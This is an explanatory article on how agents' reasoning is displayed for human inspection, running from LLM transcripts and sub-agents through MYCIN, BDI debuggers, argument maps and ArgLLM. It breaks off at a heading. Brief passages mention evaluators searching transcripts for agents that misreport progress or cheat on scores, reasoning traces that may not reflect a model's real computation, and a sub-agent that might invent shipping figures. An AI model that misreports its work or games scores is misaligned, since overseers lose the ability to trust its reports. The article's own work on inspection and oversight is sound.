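# Visual displays of software agents' reasoning for human inspection

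## What is there to show when a software agent reasons?

Visual displays of a software agent's reasoning are diagrams, graphs and timelines that let a person check what a program did to reach an answer, and why. Before language models existed, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules already gave their users some account of those conclusions. Most displays now in development are for agents built on a large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Such an agent may search the web, edit files or place orders. It leaves a written record that is usually far longer than its answer, and the display helps people inspect that record.

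An agent, in the broad sense, is a program that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its actions as it goes, but people in the field disagree about which programs qualify. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that some of its customers use the word for systems that work on their own for long periods, while others use it for programs that follow a fixed script. Anthropic calls the scripted programs workflows and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process and the use of tools. The distinction matters for displays because an engineer can draw a workflow's steps from its code before it runs, whereas a picture of an agent's steps has to come from a record of the run.

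### The parts of a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final output, and a transcript is the full record of that run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, includes in this record the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and any intermediate results. Other writers call the same record a trace or a trajectory. "Trace" can be confusing because a reasoning trace is only the text a language model writes before its answer, also known as its chain of thought. Developers now train some models to write this text routinely, and *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a system for visualizing it, treats it as an output in its own right.

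A tool is software outside the model, such as a search engine or a file reader, and a tool call is the model's request to use it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a question and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the code, sends the result back, and receives either a final answer or another tool call. In the guide's example, someone asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls the weather tool with Paris as the location, gets back a temperature of 25 degrees and includes it in the answer. The model doesn't run any code itself, so a transcript combines the reasoning, tool calls and answer written by the model with tool results returned by ordinary software.

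A sub-agent is a separate agent that the main agent starts for part of the job. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a toolkit in which a sub-agent normally begins with a fresh conversation, receives nothing from the main conversation except the request the main agent writes for it, and sends back only its final message. Its tool calls and their results do not appear in the main conversation. Anthropic counts this as a benefit because the main conversation does not fill up with dozens of files. However, someone inspecting only the main conversation sees the sub-agent's conclusion without the evidence for it.

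Many displays are graphs, which consist of nodes (the items) and edges (the links between them). The designer decides what an edge means, and a reader who guesses can badly misread the display. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe a graph format, Graphectory, whose nodes are an agent's actions and whose edges represent both order in time and what they call structural navigation. In an argument map, which is a diagram of claims, an edge would instead mean that one claim supports another or counts against it.

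For example, suppose someone needs 100 units of a part and asks an agent which of two suppliers is cheaper with delivery included. Supplier A charges $4.00 a unit and supplier B charges $3.80. The instruction includes both prices but not the shipping charges.

1. The agent starts a sub-agent and asks it to find the shipping charges.
2. The sub-agent looks them up, saves a note ("A $60, B $95") and reports that the note is ready.
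3. The agent opens the note with a file-reading tool.
4. In its reasoning trace the agent works out the totals: 100 × $4.00 + $60 = $460 for A, and 100 × $3.80 + $95 = $475 for B.
5. The agent recommends A.

B has the lower unit price, $380 against $400, so the decision depends on the shipping charges, which came from the sub-agent. If the sub-agent had swapped them, the true totals would be $495 for A and $440 for B, and the same calculation would have cost the buyer $55. The note also doesn't belong clearly to either of the two sorts of author, because ordinary software returned it to the main agent as a tool result, but a model wrote the words in it. The transcript shows that the file contained "A $60", but not whether A charges $60.

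### Argument, execution and computation

A designer could display three different things from this run, and much of the confusion about such displays comes from mistaking one for another.

| | Argument | Execution | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | What supports the answer | What happened, and in what order | What inside the model produced the text |
| A node, for example | The claim that A's total is $460 | The agent opens the note | Internal activity that tracks "the smaller number" |
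| An edge means | Supports, or counts against | Came after, or started | Influenced, by someone's estimate |
| Material | The answer and the reasons for it | The transcript | Measurements inside the network |

The argument for A has the recommendation at the top, the comparison of $460 with $475 under it, and the prices and shipping charges at the bottom. It doesn't depend on the order of the agent's steps, so it would be the same if the agent had looked up the shipping last. A person can judge it without knowing anything about agents, by asking whether the premises are true and whether they are enough to support the recommendation. Drawing the argument also tends to reveal unstated premises, such as the assumption here that A's parts are as good as B's, which doesn't correspond to any event in the run.

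The execution includes much that is not part of the argument, such as a page that failed to load or a file that the agent opened and never used. If the sub-agent had guessed both charges correctly, the argument would look perfect and the recommendation would be correct, and only the record of events would show that nobody had looked anything up. Huo and colleagues claim that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory. But the record covers only what is in the transcript. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent's last message tells the customer that the flight is booked, but an inspector has to check the airline's database to see whether the reservation exists.

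The computation is the very large number of arithmetical operations the model performs while producing each piece of text. None of these operations appears in the transcript. The model may have recommended A because $460 is less than $475, or because A came first in the instruction. The argument is equally good and the events are the same in both cases. Felder and colleagues draw a similar boundary between high-level, symbolic explanations and low-level, mechanistic ones, and they place their own system on the symbolic side.

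In practice, one picture often mixes these. For example, an arrow from the shipping note to the recommendation may mean only that the agent read the note before recommending A, which is a fact about the run. Readers will naturally take it to mean that the note was a reason for recommending A, or even that the note caused the recommendation. Those are claims about the other two objects, and the record of events does not establish them.

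### Who looks, and what they have to decide

Developers inspect a run because something went wrong and they have to decide what to change. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft who build teams of agents. They wanted to find where a run went off course, stop the agents there and try something else, and for that they mostly need to see the execution.

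Evaluators measure what an agent can do and how it tends to behave, and they have to decide how to interpret its score. The UK AI Security Institute reads transcripts to learn why an agent failed or succeeded, since a bug or a refusal can look like a lack of ability, and to check whether the agent misreports its progress. CAISI, the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searches transcripts for cheating, where the agent gets the score without doing the task as intended. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, a package for analysing long runs, point out that a result depends on both the model and the system around it, such as its tools and text budget, so an evaluator who sees only the final score may attribute the result to the wrong one.

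End users must decide whether to rely on the one answer in front of them. The buyer of the 100 parts needs to see that the totals include shipping and where the shipping charges came from, but she doesn't need to know how the sub-agent worked. Felder and colleagues designed their display for people without specialist knowledge of AI. They reasoned that an explanation is useful only to the extent that its reader can understand it and act on it.

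### Why plain text fails at length

Readers can check the supplier run without a diagram because it fits on half a page. Epperson and colleagues worked with two tasks that sound hardly bigger. One asked how many at bats a certain New York Yankee had in the 1977 baseball season, and the other asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. A team of five agents got both answers wrong, after exchanging 71 messages (6,368 words) on the baseball question and 90 messages (7,230 words) on the other. The longer log takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. The developers whom the researchers interviewed read such logs by printing every message to the screen, saving all the messages as a single text file and going through it afterwards.

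Reasoning traces grow in the same way. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Felder and colleagues cite a small reasoning model that averages over 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. Evaluators now face runs of many millions of tokens.

Raw logs are hard to inspect because of their order as well as their length. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugger for coding agents, observes that these logs put prompts, responses, tool calls and outputs into one long sequence. An inspector usually wants to compare items that are far apart in that sequence. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands its instruction at the first step and shows no sign of it until it falls into an endless loop much later. A summary is quicker to read, but Felder and colleagues point out that it removes the link between a statement and the passage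 behind it. A reader who doubts the summary then has to return to the whole log.

The usual way to display a long transcript follows a rule from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996), which observed that a page of information is easy to explore but a book or a library is not. It proposed this order for exploring large collections: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The overview covers the whole collection, even if only coarsely. Zooming enlarges the part of interest, and filtering removes what is of no interest. Details on demand means that selecting an item shows everything about it. On the supplier run, the overview might be a single line with the recommendation, the two totals and a mark for the sub-agent. The inspector zooms in on the sub-agent, filters out everything except tool calls, and opens the one that fetched the shipping charges, so she reads only the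 30 or so words of the transcript that the decision depends on.

Shneiderman kept rediscovering the rule in his projects and printed it once for each of them, but he did not derive it from an experiment and called it only a starting point. The four experts who tried early versions of the ReTrace display all followed this order, reading summaries first and then a few selected passages. This is mild support, because the prototypes offered them summaries to begin with. Shneiderman also noted that a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not where the city is may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. Similarly, a text search will serve an inspector who already knows which phrase she wants better than any graph.

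Shneiderman's paper also sorts collections by their shape, which helps in choosing a display. A plain transcript is linear, and its events fit on a timeline once they have start and finish times. Agents and their sub-agents usually form a tree, in which every item except the root has exactly one parent. In what Shneiderman calls a network, an item may link to any number of others. The argument for supplier A is a network despite looking like a tree, because the shipping note supports both totals and so has two parents. Shneiderman called drawing networks an "old but still imperfect art".

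### Where a display can mislead

The picture may misrepresent the text, because almost every overview contains interpretation, now often by another language model. AgentStepper, for example, has a language model condense each event into a single sentence. Pilditch and colleagues therefore separate recorded facts from judged labels. Some parts of their software copy facts, such as the number of tokens in each turn, without consulting a model. Others ask a language model to classify what the agent was doing, and the resulting label may be wrong even when several judges agree on it. Pilditch and colleagues note that agreement bears on whether a label is reliable, but checking its validity requires comparison with something better, usually an expert's verdict. Their labels for sub-agents come from the main agent's instructions, so they describe what the main agent asked for, which may differ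 from what the sub-agent did. In the supplier run, a box marked "looked up shipping charges" would appear even if the sub-agent had made the charges up. Anyone who has the full transcript, including the sub-agent's part, can catch this kind of error if the display links each box to its source.

The text may misrepresent the computation, and rereading the transcript does not help here because its accuracy is what is in doubt. The model could have settled on A for some reason it never wrote down and then produced sums that fitted. Felder and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how accurately the reasoning traces they display reflect the underlying process. They also describe a reasoning model as one that "thinks out loud" and externalises part of its computation. Both statements can be true, but it matters a great deal which part is externalised, and a drawing of the trace cannot show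 that. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the match between a trace and what determined the answer, and they test it by experiment.

A picture of the computation itself does not remove the doubt either, since it may be incomplete. An attribution graph, for example, shows estimated influences between a model's internal features on a single prompt. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have isolated and often named. Anything they have not isolated is missing from the graph or appears only as an unexplained remainder. A graph of the supplier run might show a clear path from the two shipping charges to the recommendation of A but omit a stronger path from the order in which the instruction named the suppliers. The transcript would not reveal the omission. Because each graph covers a single prompt, a graph for an order of 100 units also might not hold for an order of 200.

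## How did expert systems and rule-based agents display their reasoning?

Expert systems gave specialist advice by applying rules that programmers had written with the help of human experts. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections such as meningitis. Its designers planned for explanations from the beginning because they thought doctors would be more willing to accept a computer's advice if they could ask for the reasons. MYCIN printed its explanations as text, but the commands for requesting them let a doctor move up and down a tree of reasoning steps.

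### MYCIN's tree of goals and rules

A MYCIN rule has a premise, which lists conditions, and a conclusion. Rule 9, for example, applies to an organism that is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round. Its conclusion is that the organism is Neisseria, with a certainty factor of 0.8. A certainty factor measures how strongly the premise supports the conclusion and is not a probability.

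MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working back from the question to the facts. To identify an organism, it tried the rules with conclusions about the organism's identity. Testing a rule required the values in its premise. If a value was missing, finding it became a new goal, with its own rules to try. A chain ended when the program could get the value by asking the doctor.

The program recorded all this in a history tree. Each node held a goal and the question or rules the program had used to pursue it. An edge connected a goal to a lower one whose value was needed by a rule under the upper goal. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a consultation in which a doctor moves through three rules. The program has just asked its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

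1. The doctor types WHY. The program prints Rule 37 and explains that it is trying to find the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.
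2. The doctor types WHY again. The program moves up to Rule 3, which uses the category to find the organism's identity.
3. The doctor types HOW 1.3, which is the number printed beside the statement that the organism is facultative. The program moves down to Rule 27, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow with oxygen present).
4. The doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the staining result. There is no rule to print this time, because the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11.

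WHY traces a question to the rule that uses the answer, and then to the goal that the rule serves. HOW traces a conclusion back through the rules that produced it, eventually reaching something the doctor typed.

The tree also kept failed rules and why they failed, so the program could answer questions about what it had not concluded. When a doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus, the program finds that only Rule 33 could have led to streptococcus. Rule 33 requires a round organism, and this one is a rod. Scott and colleagues handled such questions with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. They claim that the answers were comprehensive, but support this with sample sessions and report no test with doctors.

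In MYCIN, the argument for an answer, the events of the run and the computation were nearly the same, whereas in a language-model agent all three can differ. MYCIN's interpreter executed a rule, such as Rule 37, and the explanation program translated that same rule into English, so a change to the rule would change both the diagnosis and the explanation. This correspondence failed where the program did something that no rule described. At first, for example, ordinary code chose the drugs, and the explanation commands could not justify that choice as they justified a diagnosis.

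### What the rules left out

In 1979 William Clancey completed GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had assumed that students would understand rules taken from experts, and he was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, gives this rule as an example: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know that reason to work out when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child and the teeth matter less.

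The rules also obscured strategy, meaning the order in which a doctor investigates a case. Rule 535 concerns meningitis in patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition comes first so that the program won't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. The order makes no logical difference, and nothing in the rule distinguishes this precaution from the medical evidence.

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered each rule. It therefore considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroid treatment (Rule 543) for no medical reason. But it established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the meningitis was bacterial, because the rule writers had put the conditions in that order. A trace shows both sequences in the same way, so a student who imitated it would learn a piece of medical method along with an accident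 of data entry and could not tell them apart.

Clancey thinks experts mostly did not arrive at such rules by working through every step and then condensing the result, although the common term "compiled" knowledge suggests they did. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The intermediate steps stay the same from patient to patient, so an expert has no need to go through them each time. If Clancey is right, recording an expert's reasoning more carefully would not recover all the missing reasons.

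A satisfying explanation may be false. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid. A display that included it would probably please students more than one that showed only the rule, but it would misinform them.

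Clancey objects to adding the missing causal steps to the rules because doctors often can't observe those steps. For instance, they may infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis, so that information can't help them reach it. There is also no natural place to stop adding steps, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon has to include chemical bonding. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) addressed the problem of depth with a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adjusted its explanations to the user, partly by tracking which knowledge was complex and which was important.

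Clancey preferred to leave the working rules unchanged and store the reasons for them separately. He wrote a program that explained 40 of MYCIN's rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the usual course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. MYCIN performed well without these explanations, but Clancey objected to how little a person could learn from the rules alone, especially about handling an unusual case.

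### Keeping the reasons in the program

*Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) identified much the same gap two years before Clancey's article. The usual methods translated a program's code, or a trace of its execution, into English. They could describe what the program did, but they couldn't justify it unless someone had written the justification in advance. Swartout argued that programmers need the knowledge behind a justification only while they are writing the program, so the finished code does not contain it.

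His remedy, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have software write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. He applied it to a system that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. XPLAIN starts with a general goal, facts about the medical domain and principles for using those facts. An automatic programmer breaks the goal into smaller, more specific goals until it arrives at code that can run. To justify a piece of the code, XPLAIN traces it back through the record to the facts and principles that led to it.

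If the tetracycline rule were built this way, its code would stay linked to the fact that tetracycline discolours growing teeth and to the principle of avoiding drugs that cause lasting harm when a safer one will do. This is much better than a justification added afterwards, because the fact and the principle actually produced the code, just as MYCIN's rules actually produced its diagnoses. However, a person still has to supply the facts and principles, and the record doesn't show what supports them. If the claim about teeth were false, the system would generate a bad rule with a coherent justification.

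Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which represents diagnostic strategy separately from medical facts. The group needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for. NEOMYCIN replaces an age condition hidden in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism with a general instruction to check for anything that would make a question inappropriate. Because the strategy is represented separately, a display could show it.

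*GUIDON-WATCH* (Richer and Clancey, 1985) describes a graphic interface for watching NEOMYCIN at work. It ran on a workstation with a mouse and a black-and-white screen of 1024 by 808 pixels, and it showed the reasoning in several windows. One window contained a tree of possible diagnoses. When the program began to consider a disease, the disease's name flashed and then a box appeared around it. The box became fainter if the program later dropped the disease. A student could watch the search go up the tree to compare broad categories of disease before it went down to particular diseases.

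Another window listed everything that could count as evidence for a chosen diagnosis. Confirmed findings and successful rules appeared in bold, while negative findings and failed rules were greyed over. Items the program had not yet looked into appeared in ordinary type, so users could distinguish them from evidence against the diagnosis. Clicking on an item brought up further details, as Shneiderman would recommend in his rule eleven years later.

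A third window displayed the current chain of tasks. In the published example, the program asks whether a patient called Mary is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The chain shows that the program is testing for tuberculous meningitis and has reached a rule that depends on whether she takes steroids. It first checks whether she is a compromised host, then whether her immune system is suppressed, and then whether she takes steroids. A "no" to the first question would make the other two unnecessary. A fixed diagram showed all the paths the program could take, and a separate tree of completed tasks showed which ones it had taken in this consultation.

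Richer and Clancey point out that graphics can show reasoning only to the extent that the program represents it explicitly. The same windows would not have revealed the reasoning MYCIN left implicit, because they would have shown the age condition in Rule 535 as one more piece of medical evidence.

There is little evidence from users. Several people found the interface simple and consistent, but those who didn't know NEOMYCIN had difficulty seeing how or when it would help them. Richer and Clancey expected medical students to need some instruction before they could understand the task windows. They had scheduled an informal evaluation with Stanford students for autumn 1985, and they report no measurements of learning or of errors found.

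### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

Other researchers applied similar ideas to programs that act as well as advise. Languages such as AgentSpeak and GOAL let a programmer define an agent by its beliefs, goals and rules for choosing actions. A belief is a stored statement that the program treats as true, and a goal is something it has to bring about. In AgentSpeak, a plan is a list of steps with a condition that determines when the agent may use it. An interpreter updates the beliefs, selects a plan whose condition holds, carries out a step and repeats.

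Such an agent could handle the purchase of 100 parts. Its beliefs would include the unit prices and shipping charges of suppliers A and B, and it would have one plan to order from A if A's total is lower and another to order from B if B's is lower. A mind inspector is a window that lists an agent's current beliefs, goals and plans in progress. If A's total were lower, the window would show the prices and shipping charges, the goal of buying the parts and the plan to order from A just before the order. The interpreter uses these same entries to choose what to do. But the window shows only the present, so if the agent had used a wrong shipping charge and later corrected it, the developer would see only the corrected figure.

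Explaining a past action therefore requires a history. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) proposed answering a developer's "why?" questions by tracing an agent's behaviour back to its sources in the program, starting with the agent's beliefs. *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) formally defined "why?" and "why not?" questions and their answers for AgentSpeak. In the supplier example, the answer to "why did it order from A?" would cite the goal, the plan and the fact that A's total was lower when the agent chose. The answer to "why not B?" would point to the condition that failed, much as MYCIN's answer about streptococcus pointed to Rule 33.

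The case for such questions rests partly on earlier work by Ko and Myers, who built tools that answered them for programmers using Java and Alice, a language for beginners. Winikoff reports that the tools made a "dramatic difference" to debugging performance, but those programmers were not working on agents. The benefit may well carry over, but Winikoff illustrates his own definitions with a scenario, which can't establish that it does.

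Developers usually investigate a fault by running the program again, but this often fails with an agent that reacts to events in real time, because the events may not recur in the same way. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) adapts a technique that stores each run so that a developer can step backwards through it. For example, a developer could trace a mistaken order back to the moment when a wrong shipping charge entered the agent's beliefs and see where it came from. Existing tools of this kind for languages like Java slow programs down too much for practical use. An agent's choices depend on its beliefs and goals, so a recorder can focus on changes to those and ignore much of the low-level activity.

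Recording could change the behaviour of a real-time program, so Koeman and colleagues checked for this. The same tests succeeded or failed with and without their recorder. That is good evidence that the record describes the program the developer wants to understand, although it doesn't show whether she finds faults faster. Koeman and colleagues also designed a visualization of the stored run for locating faults. *Omniscient Debugging for GOAL Agents in Eclipse* describes how they put the method into a working programming environment.

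Suppose supplier A is abroad and the engineer who wrote the plans forgot about import duty. The mind inspector, the answers to "why?" and the backward replay would all correctly show that the order resulted from comparing the two totals. None would show that this was the wrong comparison to make, or whether the engineer had a reason for leaving duty out. Clancey's complaint about the tetracycline rule was the same. The problem arises even though the displayed rules did produce the action, and a reader can't assume even that about a language model's reasoning trace.

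## How can an argument be drawn so that its support can be checked?

An argument map lets a reader question the claims in an argument one at a time. This could help readers catch a mistake like the forgotten import duty, which the displays of rule-based programs did not reveal. A map of that decision would have a place for the assumption that unit price and shipping make up the whole cost, but whoever draws the map still has to think to include it.

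### The parts of a map

Each box in a map holds a claim, a full statement that could be true or false, such as "A charges $60 for shipping" rather than just the topic "shipping". *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical set of conventions. A green bracket labelled "because" joins a conclusion to the claims that support it, and a red bracket labelled "however" joins it to an objection. A dashed border marks a premise that the original text left unstated.

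The brackets also distinguish joint support from separate support. "A's total is $460" and "B's total is $475" jointly support "A is cheaper", because neither figure alone settles which supplier costs less. If A also usually delivers on time, that is a separate reason for choosing it. If the $460 turned out to be wrong, the price comparison would fail even though B's figure was correct, but the delivery record would still count. A diagram with one plain arrow per claim doesn't show this difference, so a reader might think that losing one of three arrows leaves two-thirds of the case.

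Scholars of argument call joint support "linked" and separate support "convergent". *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) also defines serial arguments, which form a chain, and divergent arguments, in which one premise supports several claims. The supplier argument is serial because the shipping note supports a total, which in turn supports the recommendation. It is also divergent because the note supports both totals, so anyone checking the argument should start with the note.

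An objection can target either a claim or the step from one claim to another. Suppose someone argues for choosing supplier B because its unit price is lower. Someone who objects that unit prices omit shipping is disputing the step from that price to choosing B, not the price itself. In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the general statement behind such a step its warrant. Here the warrant is that the supplier with the lower unit price costs less overall. If the diagram gives the warrant its own box, a reader can see that it is false.

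*Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (2018) points out that Toulmin's model does not help much in deciding whether a warrant is good. Students in that study were instead taught standard questions for each common type of argument. For an argument from price, a suitable question would be whether the buyer will have to pay anything else, and asking it might well have revealed the import duty.

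Such diagrams are much older than computers. Richard Whately's logic textbook of 1826 recommended drawing arguments as trees, and in the early twentieth century the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore charted the evidence in court cases with numbered premises. In the 1970s Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel developed issue-based information systems (IBIS), which organise a discussion around a question, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each answer. An IBIS map of the supplier decision would start from "Which supplier?" and give A and B equal places, so the format suits a decision that is still open.

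Software has to store these distinctions in a file. The Argument Interchange Format lets different programs exchange arguments. Researchers who met in Budapest in 2005 began work on it and published a draft in 2006. The format has four main types of node.

| Node | What it holds | In the supplier argument |
|---|---|---|
| I-node | A piece of information, such as a claim | "A's total is $460" |
| RA-node | One use of a rule of inference | The step from the two totals to "A is cheaper" |
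| CA-node | One use of a rule of conflict | The clash between "choose A" and "choose B" |
| PA-node | One use of a rule of preference | Ranking total cost above unit price |

A later extension added F-nodes for the general patterns that the RA-, CA- and PA-nodes apply. Each inference in the format is its own node, so an objection can target the inference without challenging the claims it connects.

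### Does mapping improve people's reasoning?

Most of the evidence comes from teaching, and the study by Cullen and colleagues is among the best. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. Another 56 first-years served as controls. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, compared with 0.5 more for the controls. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), a fairly large effect for a single course.

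Princeton's enrolment rules prevented random assignment, so Cullen and colleagues looked for controls mainly among students who had wanted a place in the seminar but hadn't got one. The seminar group's starting scores were about 1.5 questions lower than the controls'. Adjusting for this difference reduces the group's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. A bigger problem is that the seminar students spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and received individual feedback, while the controls had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this design how much of the gain came from the diagrams.

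Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011) tested this more directly with 81 psychology students in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*. One group learned mapping for eight weeks, another learned to write arguments as indented outlines, and a control group did neither. Afterwards, both trained groups scored higher than the controls in inductive reasoning. The mapping group also scored higher than the controls in evaluation, and the outlining group did so in analysis. The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly. With roughly 27 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for maps. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from working out an argument's structure, whether or not the argument is drawn.

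*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports the most favourable figures. Van Gelder pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course and found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive mapping. For comparison, he cites gains of 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from critical-thinking courses in general. These come from other studies with other students, so they are a weak substitute for control groups. Van Gelder also develops mapping software, and many of the 26 studies were unpublished.

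Measured gains also depend on the test. Cullen and colleagues report that when students in some recent mapping studies took two tests, their gains on the law school questions were a third as large as on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which most of the earlier studies had used. Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomised trial. The literature has since grown, but *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies, found few large controlled experiments, and 26 of the studies had fewer than 50 participants.

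A person inspecting an agent usually reads an argument map drawn by someone else or by a program, which may help less than drawing one. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) found that students who studied an argument as a map remembered more of it immediately afterwards than students who read it as text. In one experiment with an argument of 30 statements, map readers averaged 10.8 out of 24 on a recall test and text readers averaged 7.8. A week later there was no significant difference. Map readers were also no better at classifying statements as supporting or refuting the central claim, and in the experiment that reported scores for this task, both groups scored only slightly above chance. However, the students answered from memory, whereas an inspector can keep the map in view. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that maps of language models'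 explanations made people better at judging when to trust an answer on verbal problems but worse on visual ones.

### Computing which arguments survive

A map leaves its reader to work out which side wins. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung defined a framework in which a computer can do this. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation, which lists the pairs in which one argument attacks another. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation. For the supplier decision, take these three:

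- a: "Choose B, because its unit price is lower."
- b: "The unit price omits shipping, which reverses the order."
- c: "Choose A, because its total is lower."

Argument b attacks a. Arguments a and c attack each other, because the buyer needs only one supplier.

There are several rules for deciding which arguments to accept. The most cautious gives the grounded extension, which a person can find by hand. The person first accepts every argument that has no attacker and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. They then accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat these steps until nothing changes. Here nothing attacks b, so b is accepted. Since b attacks a, a is rejected. The only attacker of c is a, so c is accepted. The grounded extension is {b, c}, which means choosing A.

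In formal terms, a set S defends an argument x if some member of S attacks each attacker of x. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the result of starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops growing:

F(∅) = {b}, F({b}) = {b, c}, F({b, c}) = {b, c}.

Removing b leaves a and c attacking each other with nothing to break the tie. The grounded extension is then empty, so the framework recommends neither supplier. The case for A therefore depends on the point about shipping, which a reader might not guess from c's mention of the total.

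A weakness of the method is that it accepts any argument that nobody has attacked. Suppose someone adds d, "the sub-agent swapped the shipping charges", which attacks both b and c. The grounded extension becomes {a, d}, and the recommendation changes to B, whether or not d is true. If an inspector checks the suppliers' websites and adds e, "the charges match the published rates", e defeats d and the recommendation returns to A. The computation reliably determines what follows from the attacks, but someone still has to check whether the shipping charges are correct.

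### Language models that argue both sides

Drawing up the arguments by hand takes time, and Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model do it in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. Their system, ArgLLM, judges whether a claim is true. It uses an extension of Dung's framework that includes support as well as attack, and it gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for its strength before considering any other argument. The process has three stages.

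1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt tells it to return "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument.
2. A separate prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. These figures become the base scores.
3. Ordinary software combines the scores by a fixed formula. ArgLLM labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5 and false otherwise.

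The model can also write one argument for and one against each of its first two arguments, which gives a tree of seven nodes including the claim.

The formula is called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters into one number s and the strengths of all the attackers into another number t. For strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined value is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. Two supporters with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, for instance, combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The formula then adjusts the base score v₀ of the claim:

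- if s is greater than t, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − t);
- if t is greater than s, it is v₀ − v₀(t − s);
- if they are equal, it stays at v₀.

For example, the claim that A is cheaper than B with delivery included might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. If the model scores the supporting argument, which compares the totals, at 0.8 and the attacking argument, which is based on B's lower unit price, at 0.4, the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7, so it counts as true. Without the supporting argument, its strength would be 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and it would count as false.

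Multiplication is a better way to settle this claim than such scores. Freedman and colleagues had less clear-cut questions in mind, such as whether to drink milk when you have a cough.

A person can also correct the verdict by editing the graph. In one example, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an opposing argument never raises it. The same holds for adding arguments. This is an advantage over arguing with a chatbot, whose response to a correction is unpredictable. But a correction to the graph can still have no effect. For example, if one attacker already has a strength of 1, adding more attackers changes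 nothing.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

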